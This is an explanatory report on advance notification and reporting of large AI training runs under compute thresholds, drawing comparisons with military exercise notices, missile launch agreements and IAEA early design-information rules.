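# Advance notification and reporting of large AI training runs

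## What a training-run declaration is

A training-run declaration is a formal statement that an AI developer makes to a public authority about a large training run, the computation that produces or changes a model's parameters. Developers make some declarations before the run starts and others after it ends. The European Union requires them, and the United States did from October 2023 to January 2025. Some proposals would have an international body collect them.

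Suppose a company plans to train a language model with 200 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one), and wants to sell access to it in Europe. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the company should estimate the total computation before the main run begins, which in this case is about 2.4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. That exceeds the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, so the company must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. Its notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method behind it. The company can then start training without waiting for a reply, because the European Commission's text of the Act's *Article 52* does not require it to obtain permission.

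### Training, operations and thresholds

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure, and training adjusts those numbers. In pre-training, the first and usually the longest stage, the training program runs text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the measured error, called the loss. Post-training includes later stages such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which developers score the model's outputs and adjust the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

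Pre-training used to take nearly all the computation. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pre-training computation, and 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in a study for the Commission also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, reported that post-training took about 20% of the training computation for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Legal definitions differ on which of these stages count.

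Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a run. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with FLOP. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. On that analogy, FLOP per second is the car's speed. Heim and Koessler use the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip with a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second. In a week at full speed, it performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP, so developers use tens of thousands at once.

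A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. According to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), the American order of 2023 set a general threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten. The company that used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would have had to notify the EU but not the US government.

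### Two ways to estimate a run

The company could reach its figure from the design of the model or from the machines that will train it.

The estimate from the model uses this approximation:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 2 × 10^11 parameters on 2 × 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 2 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

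A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. The formula leaves out the extra computation needed for very long passages of text, but such omissions tend to be small in practice. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the short formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

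The estimate from the hardware is a product of four quantities:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data to move through memory and for other calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. Peak speed is close to 10^15 FLOP per second for a recent chip such as Nvidia's H100, but it depends on the number format. Halving the precision typically doubles the speed, so the estimate has to use the peak for the format that the run uses.

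At 40% utilisation, 20,000 such chips perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP per second. They would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 10^26 FLOP. The company's smaller run of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 35 days on the same cluster.

Before the run, utilisation is the most uncertain input to this calculation. At 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the run would take 289 days rather than 145; at 60%, it would take 96. The estimate from the model does not depend on utilisation, but it holds only if the company trains the planned model on the planned amount of data. According to Erben and colleagues, the two methods usually agree to within a factor of two even when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. The European Commission accepts either method and allows an error of 30%. That margin does not affect whether the duty applies to a run at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but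 it could change the answer for a run at 9 × 10^24, so the Commission expects developers who start below the threshold to keep monitoring their totals.

### Notifying, reporting, registering, licensing

Writers use several terms for the obligations a developer might have to an authority, and do not always use them consistently. The most important difference is whether anyone can stop a training run.

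| Instrument | What happens | Can the authority stop the run with it? |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notification | The developer declares a run before it starts, or before it crosses a threshold | No |
| Report after the fact | The developer declares a run that has ended | No, the run is over |
| Registry | The authority keeps a standing record of declared runs or models | No, unless the law makes entry a condition of training |
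| Licence | The authority permits a developer to train at large scale | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing the licence |
| Approval | The authority permits one particular run | Yes, by withholding consent |

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats some of these as successive steps that a government might take as models become more capable. Developers would first notify the government of planned runs. Later they might also have to submit a risk assessment, perhaps a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those already required for nuclear power plants. Only the last step would make developers wait for a regulator to approve particular runs, as regulators now do for rocket launches and certain dangerous biological experiments. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation, includes licences for training near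 the threshold, partly to stop a firm from training half a model on one cloud order and the rest on another.

The labels can mislead. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) uses "pre-registration" to mean filing details of an upcoming run with a state body, which is advance notification. The European Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as carrying systemic risk. This list is a registry of models, and being on it does not give permission to train.

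Enforcement powers can still back a duty to notify, but they are found elsewhere in the law. Belfield proposes that governments halt runs that break set standards, including the duty to notify. If notification were the only standard, a government could stop a run for being undeclared, but not a declared run that looked dangerous. European law applies at a later stage. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. A company that fears losing its European customers may well cancel a run, but this commercial pressure is quite different from a power to forbid training.

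### What declarations are for

If a declaration does not let anyone stop a run, it needs some other justification. Its supporters have offered four.

The most common purpose of a declaration is early warning. Before the 2023 US executive order, only the companies knew the specifics of their largest runs, and the US government typically learned of a new model when the public did, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists reporting as one way a government could detect risks before they become imminent. No model exists yet when the notice arrives, and Erben and colleagues concede that the information may be of limited value for assessing risk, but it gives the authority time to prepare. In their example, an authority that needs four weeks to find staff and set up tests has to hear of the run at least four weeks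 before the model is finished.

A declaration also gives inspectors a baseline. Erben and colleagues propose that developers submit both compute estimates, and that a discrepancy of more than tenfold be treated as evidence of non-compliance. Belfield proposes that auditors receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. These reports are much more useful to an authority that already has a list of declared runs, because it can look for heavy chip use that doesn't match any of them.

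Declarations can also provide evidence for policy. Governments that regulate large runs may not know how many there are. Erben and colleagues forecast the cumulative number of models above 10^25 FLOP for three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007 across those dates. That range is too wide for an agency that must evaluate these models to plan its staffing. Complete declarations would replace the forecast with a count. Reports after the fact would serve this purpose nearly as well, because a count does not require advance notice.

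The last purpose is reassurance between rivals. Belfield wants governments to be confident that nobody is conducting unsafe or secret runs, first at home and then abroad, through an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Heim and Koessler likewise suggest that measurements of compute could support verifiable commitments between companies and even between states. This is the hardest of the four purposes to achieve. A domestic regulator can get some use out of an unverified declaration because it can demand documents later and punish lies, but a rival state usually cannot do either.

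### Why compute became the trigger

A duty to declare needs a rule about which runs it covers. The rule can use compute, because developers can estimate it before training. They reserve chips and set budgets months ahead, and they have strong financial reasons to get the estimate right. Legislators worry about what a model can do, but as Belfield points out, people often discover a model's capabilities only after training, or even after release, when it is too late for advance notice.

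Researchers can forecast capabilities to some extent. They have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between pre-training compute and the resulting loss, and Erben and colleagues note that compute also gives some guide to average performance across many tasks. It is a poor guide to performance on any single task, and dangerous abilities, such as skill at computer intrusion, are single tasks in this sense. Before a run, it is much harder for a developer to say whether the model will be able to break into a bank's computer systems than to say how many FLOP the run will use.

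Heim and Koessler, who made the original case most fully, add several practical advantages. Compute is a single number that is easy to calculate, and cloud companies can check it without seeing the model's design or data. It is hard to game because using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model, whereas a developer could hold down a model's score on a particular test without giving up much. Compute also rises with spending. At 2024 prices, they put the chip time for a run of 10^25 FLOP at about $7 million and for 10^26 at about $70 million, so thresholds at those levels would exclude most universities and small firms. Pistillo and colleagues record that OpenAI and Microsoft both floated compute thresholds in May 2023, with Microsoft remarking that compute might be "the best option on offer today".

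Compute is not a good measure of danger. It correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each of these correlations is loose. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it "a very imperfect proxy", and Heim and Koessler say much the same. Compute can overstate or understate a model's danger. One of the Commission's examples is a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech. On compute alone it would look like a general-purpose model, because it exceeds the Commission's indicative threshold of 10^23. A small model trained on biological data, however, might be dangerous well below any general threshold, and the separate American threshold of 10^23 was a way of catching such models.

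Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. They would use compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer study, and let tests of the finished model decide which safeguards it needs. This seems right, and it makes compute a better trigger for notification than for licensing. If the threshold catches a harmless run, a duty to notify means some paperwork for the developer, while a licensing rule might delay the developer by months. The argument is weaker for dangerous runs that fall below the threshold and go undeclared. Such runs have become more of a worry as capability gains increasingly come from post-training, a trend that Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe in the second *International AI Safety Report*. By 2026 the threshold itself was in dispute.

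## Advance notice of missile launches and military exercises, 1975 to 2026

In the 1970s, governments began giving rivals advance notice of some military activities. Troops gathering near a border for an exercise look much like troops about to invade, and a missile test looks at first like an attack. Advance notice keeps the other side from having to guess. The notification agreements do not let the recipient veto the activity, so they are the closest precedent for a duty to give notice of a training run.

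### Exercise notices from Helsinki to Vienna

The first general rule for exercises appeared in the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), the predecessor of the OSCE. In Helsinki, 35 states from both Cold War blocs agreed to notify one another of manoeuvres exceeding 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead, through ordinary diplomatic channels. The notice gave the manoeuvre's name and purpose, the states and forces involved, the area and the expected dates. The rule was voluntary and had a large geographical gap, because a state whose territory extended beyond Europe, such as the Soviet Union, was expected to report only manoeuvres within 250 km of its frontier with other European members.

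Eleven years later the same states adopted much stricter rules in the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986). They lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the lead time to 42 days, and required states to invite foreign observers to the largest exercises. They also gave one another the right to on-site inspections, which the Soviet Union accepted only in the last weeks of the talks. The threshold was among the last points they settled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved*, NATO accepted a higher threshold than it wanted, but its military advisers did not expect the difference to matter much.

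The Vienna Document, which the members first adopted in 1990 and reissued in 2011, lowered the numbers again.

| Rules | Notice due | Lead time | Observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | Above 25,000 troops | 21 days | If the host chooses |
| Stockholm, 1986 | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 42 days | From 17,000 troops |
| Vienna, 2011 version | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks | 42 days | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |

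The Vienna Document sets separate thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery, and lower ones for landings and parachute assaults. It also requires far more detailed notice than in 1975. The notice lists the troops from each state, the units down to brigade or regiment, the tanks, guns and helicopters, and the planned number of aircraft sorties. For each phase, it gives the dates, tactical purpose and map coordinates. Every November, states exchange calendars of the coming year's exercises. Exercises of more than 40,000 troops must be forecast separately a year before that calendar is due, and a state may hold only one of that size in three years.

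Other governments can check the notice for themselves. Each may send two observers to an exercise above the higher threshold, where the host must brief them daily and let them see the units taking part. The Vienna Document gives the observers the job of confirming that the exercise is "non-threatening in character". States must also accept up to three inspections a year.

### Zapad 2017 and the 13,000 threshold

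An army that declares 12,900 troops for an exercise only has to submit forms. If it declares 13,000, it must also host foreign officers for as long as the exercise stays above that threshold, which gives it a strong reason to declare a lower number. *Beyond Zapad 2017* (Litzenberger, 2017) cites NATO officials as saying that Russia had declared every one of its exercises since 1991 to be below 13,000 troops. Litzenberger had just finished a term as deputy head of the US mission to NATO.

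The best-known case is Zapad 2017 ("West"), a joint exercise that Russia and Belarus held from 14 to 20 September. Belarus notified the OSCE of 12,700 troops, which was 300 below the observation threshold. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks the total down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 in Russia. TASS's *West-2017 military drills purely defensive* reports Russia's official position that it therefore had no obligation to invite observers.

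Outside estimates were much higher, though they varied. RUSI's *Formations and Units involved in ‘Zapad-2017’ Russian-Belarussian strategic exercises* used open sources and official Russian statements to count about 48,000 troops, about 23,000 of them in the areas officially set aside for Zapad. NATO (2017) published an estimate of 60,000 to 70,000. Some Western officials had predicted 100,000, but Chatham House's *Five Things to Know About the Zapad-2017 Military Exercise* (2017) judged that the true number was almost certainly lower than first reported. Even RUSI's count for the official areas alone is about 80% above the declared figure.

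NATO also compared announcements with estimates for earlier years. In the selection below, "outside" marks districts where, according to NATO, the Vienna Document did not apply.

| Exercise | Vienna Document zone | Russia's announced figure | Estimate published by NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kavkaz 2008 | Inside | 8,000 | 40,000 |
| Zapad 2009 | Inside | 11,900 | 13,000 |
| Zapad 2013 | Inside | 11,920 | 90,000 |
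| Vostok 2014 | Outside | 100,000 | 155,000 |
| Tsentr 2015 | Outside | 95,000 | 100,000–160,000 |
| Kavkaz 2016 | Inside | 12,500 | 120,000 |
| Zapad 2017 | Inside | 12,700 | 60,000–70,000 |

Russia's own announcements are stronger evidence than the estimates of NATO, which is a party to the dispute. Between 2008 and 2017, Russia never announced more than 12,700 troops for an annual exercise inside the zone, but it announced as many as 100,000 for one outside it. It seems unlikely that the Russian army needed so many fewer troops to practise for a war in the west.

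Much of the gap comes from how Russia divides its exercises. Under the Vienna Document, states count the troops in each exercise activity "conducted under a single operational command". According to Litzenberger, Russia typically runs several exercises side by side, assigns them to separate commands, and begins mobilising well before the declared start. Officials told him that signs along Belarus's western border had warned residents to stay away between the beginning of August and the end of September 2017, for an exercise that officially lasted a week. After Kavkaz 2016, the Russian news agency TASS reported more than 120,000 participants, with no more than 12,500 in the southern area at any one time. That total matches NATO's published estimate, so the two sides then disagreed only about whether it was one exercise.

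It is hard to establish that Russia broke the rule rather than evaded it, because the figure it declared kept out the observers who could have settled the question. A compute threshold has the same weakness if a developer can split one large run into several smaller ones.

Instead of full observation, Belarus offered a visit to about 90 officials, including a staff member of the Helsinki Commission, a US government body that monitors the Helsinki agreements. The staff member's account, *Witness to ZAPAD* (2017), describes a briefing on one day and a live-fire demonstration on the next. It praises the invitation but adds that guests had little chance to judge the scale of the exercise. By contrast, the US-led exercise Saber Guardian, held the same year with some 25,000 troops, was open to the observation that the Vienna Document requires, according to Litzenberger.

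### Snap exercises and hidden intentions

A state can avoid the 42-day notice requirement by not telling its own troops about an exercise in advance. The Vienna Document lets the government notify other states of such an exercise when the troops start moving, and it need not invite observers unless the exercise lasts more than 72 hours. This exemption is sensible because an army cannot test how fast its units respond to an alarm if they have known the date for six weeks.

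Russia came to use the exemption routinely. According to NATO, the chief of the Russian general staff had counted 24 large snap exercises by November 2017, held under a readiness drive that began in 2013. Some reportedly involved about 150,000 troops. One exercise of that size, in February 2014, took place in the military district bordering Ukraine and, in Litzenberger's account, masked the occupation of Crimea. Russia replies, correctly, that the rules allow snap exercises, but the PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, suggested that Russia could be more open about them.

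Exercises that governments announce can also hide an attack. Russia said 8,000 troops took part in Kavkaz 2008, which ended near the Georgian border on 2 August. The troops stayed, and five days later a force of about 40,000 began operations in Georgia. Many feared that Zapad 2017 would lead to a similar attack, but none followed. In February 2022 the Baltic states asked about Union Resolve, a joint exercise in Belarus, and were told it was under the threshold, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Later that month Russia invaded Ukraine, partly from Belarus.

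Nobody could have sorted these cases correctly from the declared numbers. A government planning an attack can announce an exercise as easily as any other government, and has more reason to. Routine notices have a more modest benefit. When most large exercises are announced and observed, an unannounced, unobserved one stands out, which gives neighbours grounds to ask questions or raise their readiness. This can produce false alarms, as it did in 2017, and Litzenberger blames such alarms on the secrecy.

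### The launch agreement of 1988

Notices of missile launches have a better record. *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces them to a 1971 US–Soviet agreement, under which each side announced launches that would leave its territory in the direction of the other. On 31 May 1988, the two governments extended the duty to every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile, in any direction. The stated aim of the 1988 agreement was to reduce the danger of war caused by "misinterpretation, miscalculation, or accident" (*Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, 1988).

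The agreement, which has six short articles, requires the launching side to state the planned date, launch area and area of impact at least 24 hours ahead. For a launch at sea, a general location is enough. The governments send notices through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they had agreed to set up the year before and staffed with translators and experts. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short delay caused by bad weather or a technical fault does not require a new one. A second agreement, from 1989, requires 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise with heavy bombers each year.

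A day is enough here because the recipient has little to do. Forty-two days gives a government time to send observers to an exercise, whereas a launch notice only has to reach the officers watching for missiles before the missile appears. (Lead times for training runs raise the same question of what the recipient needs time for.)

Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988. It probably helps that the agreement covers every launch of the listed types, so there is no threshold to stay under, and that a launch is much harder to split into smaller ones than an exercise. Both countries also have early-warning systems that detect launches, so each would soon discover a missing notice from the other, and neither gains if the other mistakes a test for an attack.

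More ambitious schemes failed. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket, which the US–Russian agreement did not cover, for an American submarine-launched missile. Partly in response, the two governments agreed in 2000 to run a joint centre in Moscow for sharing early-warning data, and to report launches of shorter-range missiles and space rockets before and after they happened. Disputes over US missile defence, and over money, liability and tax, held up both plans, and neither came into operation. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last better than broad and intrusive ones. The cases here fit that conclusion, but there are few of them.

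A country can give accurate notice of a missile launch that is part of an attack. In November 2024, Russia notified the United States before firing its new Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The notice could help the United States avoid mistaking the launch for a strike on itself, which was the only purpose of the 1988 agreement.

### The Hague Code and other launch notices

In 2002 a much larger group of states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, a political commitment against the spread of ballistic missiles. Its members agreed to notify one another of ballistic missile and space rocket launches, giving the general class of vehicle, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. They also report each year on their policies and the previous year's launches. By August 2026 the Code had 145 members, but China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel had not joined.

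The Code is looser than the 1988 agreement. It sets no clear deadline for notices and does not firmly define which launches count, according to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026). Russia began sending notices in 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States sent none. The United States started in 2010, promising notices for most of its long-range missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches*. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how well either country has complied since.

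India and Pakistan made a separate agreement in 2005 that requires at least 72 hours' notice before a five-day launch window. It does not cover cruise missiles, so no notice was required when India accidentally fired one more than 100 km into Pakistani airspace in March 2022. India did not use its hotlines to explain. Alberque and colleagues report that India acknowledged the launch 48 hours later, at a press conference.

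### What still operates in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. The agreements of 1988 and 1989 do not depend on it and remain in force. Russia had kept sending launch notices after it stopped implementing New START in 2023. In August 2026 the EU consortium wrote that both countries were still fulfilling the 1988 agreement, and RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026) reported that the Russian foreign ministry had confirmed exchanging such notices with the United States. The notices are not public, so the evidence for compliance is statements like these and the absence of accusations. The Hague Code, the Indian–Pakistani agreement and a 2009 agreement between Russia and China also continue.

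China has no such agreement with the United States, but it notified Washington and others before testing an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. Alberque and colleagues took the notice as a hopeful sign. In July 2026 China tested a submarine-launched missile that, according to Taiwanese sources, came down about 300 km east of Tonga. Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed they had received notice. The US State Department complained that its notice had arrived only hours before the launch and contained too little detail.

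On 11 August, 41 governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of all long-range missile and space launches, containing the same information as notices under the Hague Code. Their text, the Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), describes testing without sufficient notice as dangerous in itself. China's ambassador dismissed the call as political and said China had no obligation to give notice, because its earlier notices had been voluntary and it had never joined the Hague Code.

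## Early design information for nuclear facilities, 1976 to 2026

A nuclear plant takes years to build, whereas missile launches and military exercises are over within minutes or weeks. Most states must tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a new plant before it opens. The IAEA can also send its own inspectors to check what states report, which makes it an attractive model for people who want international oversight of AI.

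The duty comes from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1970. Members without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections meant to detect the diversion of uranium or plutonium to weapons. Each state signs its own safeguards agreement, which follows the IAEA's model text, *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*. The IAEA's Board of Governors, a council of member states, approved the model in 1971.

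### What inspectors learn from a design

Design information describes a nuclear facility so that inspectors can plan how to monitor it. Under the model agreement, it covers the facility's purpose, capacity, location and general layout, the flow of nuclear material through the equipment, and the operator's procedures for measuring that material. States submit it on a standard questionnaire. The version from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has fields for construction dates, working shifts, and drawings of fences, storage areas and the routes material will follow. Inspectors later use the form as a checklist, according to the IAEA's *Design Information Questionnaire*.

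With the design in hand, inspectors divide the facility into zones and keep a separate account for each:

Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

If a zone starts with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should hold 1,050 kg. If inspectors find only 1,042 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing 8 kg. The method works only if they measure in the right places. If the drawings leave out a pipe, undeclared uranium could pass through the plant without crossing any measurement point, and the accounts would still balance.

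Inspectors therefore want to see a plant during construction, before concrete covers the pipes. They can examine the documents in an office, then visit the site to compare the building with the drawings. They may return during operation and even after the plant closes. They rarely did so before 1991, according to Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues' *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (2010), a detailed history of the safeguards reforms of the 1990s. Such visits are now routine. Inspectors carried out 676 design verifications and 2,262 inspections between July 2021 and June 2022, according to the Japanese website Hiroshima for Peace.

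### Paragraph 42 and the 180-day rule

Paragraph 42 of the model agreement requires a state to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced into a new facility". The specific deadline is in Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more technical document that each state negotiates with the IAEA. The original Code 3.1, which Iran's 1976 arrangements contained, required states to submit a completed questionnaire, normally no later than 180 days before the facility was due to first receive nuclear material. In practice, states sent it 30 to 180 days ahead.

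This deadline made sense for a system built around counting nuclear material, because uranium can't be diverted from a plant before it arrives there. The IAEA thought 180 days was long enough to check the design and plan its monitoring. But as Rosenthal and colleagues point out, a state could finish a plant in secret and still comply with its agreement. The state also decided when the material would arrive, and therefore when the notice was due.

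The gap became clear after the 1991 Gulf War, when IAEA inspectors working under special powers from the UN Security Council uncovered a large secret weapons programme in Iraq. Three of its major sites, Ash Sharqat, Al Furat and Al Atheer, were well advanced but had not yet received nuclear material, so Iraq had no firm obligation to report them. Two others, Al Jesira and Al Tarmiya, were already operating with nuclear material, and hiding them broke Iraq's agreement.

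An earlier deadline would have made the three unfinished sites illegal too. It probably would not have made Iraq report them, since a government that hides working plants can also hide building sites. But an earlier deadline makes the building site itself evidence of a breach. Without one, a state caught building a secret plant can say it planned to declare it later.

### The Board's decision of 1992

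In November 1991 the IAEA's staff proposed that states report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it. The nuclear-weapon states mostly supported this, but others had practical objections. Germany, Canada, Egypt and Cuba thought it would be hard to tell what information was relevant so early. India and Zaire considered early information too trivial to be worth the cost of collecting it, and Bulgaria noted that foreign designers might have to consent to its release. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, suggested that states provide the information in stages.

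The Board approved a staged version, usually called modified Code 3.1, in February 1992. A state must send preliminary information as soon as it decides to build a facility or authorises construction, whichever comes first. At this point it reports little more than the plant's purpose, size and location. It adds detail as the design develops, and submits full questionnaires before construction and again before nuclear material arrives.

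Some governments still worried about the early deadlines. In March 1993 a British minister warned that much of the design information might not exist nine months before construction began, according to UK Parliament's *Nuclear installations*. He was discussing a parallel European rule that raised the same problem. Providing the information in stages largely solves it, because a government that has decided to build a plant knows at least roughly what it wants.

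Suppose a government decides on 1 January 2027 to build an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that reactors and bombs need. It starts construction two years later and expects the first uranium on 1 January 2034.

| Date | Stage | Original Code 3.1 | Modified Code 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Decision to build | Nothing due | Preliminary information |
| 5 July 2028 | 180 days before construction | Nothing due | Questionnaire based on the construction plans |
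| 2029 to 2033 | Construction | Nothing due until mid-2033 | Further details as the design develops |
| 5 July 2033 | 180 days before first uranium | Completed questionnaire | Questionnaire for the plant as built |

The IAEA learns of this plant six and a half years earlier under the modified version. In general, the extra warning is the time from the decision to the first delivery of nuclear material, minus 180 days. For a small plant that takes a year to build, it would be only about six months.

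According to the 1992 text, the extra time means that designers can still make room for cameras and measuring equipment, IAEA staff can develop new monitoring methods if the plant needs them, and the agency can budget for inspections. Governments still use the staged approach. Draft regulations from the UK government (2026) for nuclear facilities converted to a new use would require preliminary information when the decision to convert is made, then full questionnaires 200 days before the work starts and 200 days before nuclear material arrives.

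### Iran's dispute over the deadline

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran was still under the original Code 3.1 and could argue that it did not yet have to report the plant. In February 2003, under pressure over Natanz, it accepted the modified version.

Four years later, Iran announced that it was suspending the modified version and returning to the 180-day rule, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that Iran could not do so unilaterally. The text of Iran's safeguards agreement, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/214*, supports this. Under Article 39, the Subsidiary Arrangements can change "by agreement between the Government of Iran and the Agency". The article does not mention ratification or provide for one side to suspend what both have agreed.

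In March 2009 the IAEA's legal adviser told the Board that Iran's conduct was inconsistent with its Subsidiary Arrangements but was difficult to call a breach of the safeguards agreement itself. The IAEA had, after all, for many years accepted the 180-day rule as satisfying that agreement.

On 21 September 2009, during the dispute, Iran told the IAEA that it was building a second enrichment plant, at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. Four days later, the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services already knew about it. Iran said it had decided on the plant in the second half of 2007 and would not start operating it until 2011. Its notice was therefore more than a year early under the 180-day rule but about two years late under the modified rule.

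Even Iran's date for the decision was open to question. Satellite images showed construction at the site between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006, when Iran accepted that the modified rule applied. Iran said it had first dug the tunnels for another purpose. The modified rule's reliance on the date of a decision is a weakness, because outsiders can photograph a building site but usually have to take a government's word for when it decided what to build there.

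Iran resumed applying the modified rule, known as modified Code 3.1, in January 2016 under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers, and stopped again on 23 February 2021. Around that time it announced plans for several new reactors. The IAEA learned about some of these plans from an Iranian website and an official's speech, and has received no early design information for them. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only state under comprehensive safeguards with significant nuclear activities that does not apply the modified rule. That report describes the halt as contrary to the safeguards agreement, a firmer position than the legal adviser took in 2009. A Board resolution, the IAEA's *GOV/2026/40* (2026), also stresses that Iran is legally obliged to apply the rule.

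### A declared plant that nobody has inspected

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared nuclear material and activities. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day and the IAEA cancelled the visit.

In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the enrichment plant's design documents in Tehran if inspectors could not visit the site. Iran responded to the IAEA's requests by saying that the plant had been attacked, but did not arrange access. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. By November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report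 says* (2026). Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network at Isfahan.

The missing information matters more because the IAEA has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. It estimates that Iran had about 441 kg enriched to up to 60%, close to weapons grade, when the bombing began in June 2025. Inspectors have seen vehicles in satellite images of the tunnel entrances at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of this material, but they cannot go inside.

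Iran wrote to the IAEA in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under military threat (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The IAEA maintains that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

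The IAEA still carries out some verification in Iran. On 1–3 June 2026 its inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant and examined updated design questionnaires for three reactor units there. But Iran has declared 22 facilities, and the IAEA had no access to the ones outside Bushehr during that reporting period. The agency has learned very little from Iran's declaration of the Isfahan plant beyond the fact that the plant exists.

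### Syria's reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria had also accepted the modified rule, but it never declared the building that Israel bombed at Dair Alzour in September 2007. The United States gave the IAEA information about the site the following April. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. It maintained that the destroyed building had been a military one with no nuclear purpose.

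In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board then found that Syria had breached its safeguards agreement, citing Syria's failure to provide design information under Code 3.1. It voted 17 to 6 to report the matter to the Security Council, with Russia and China opposed, but the Council took no action.

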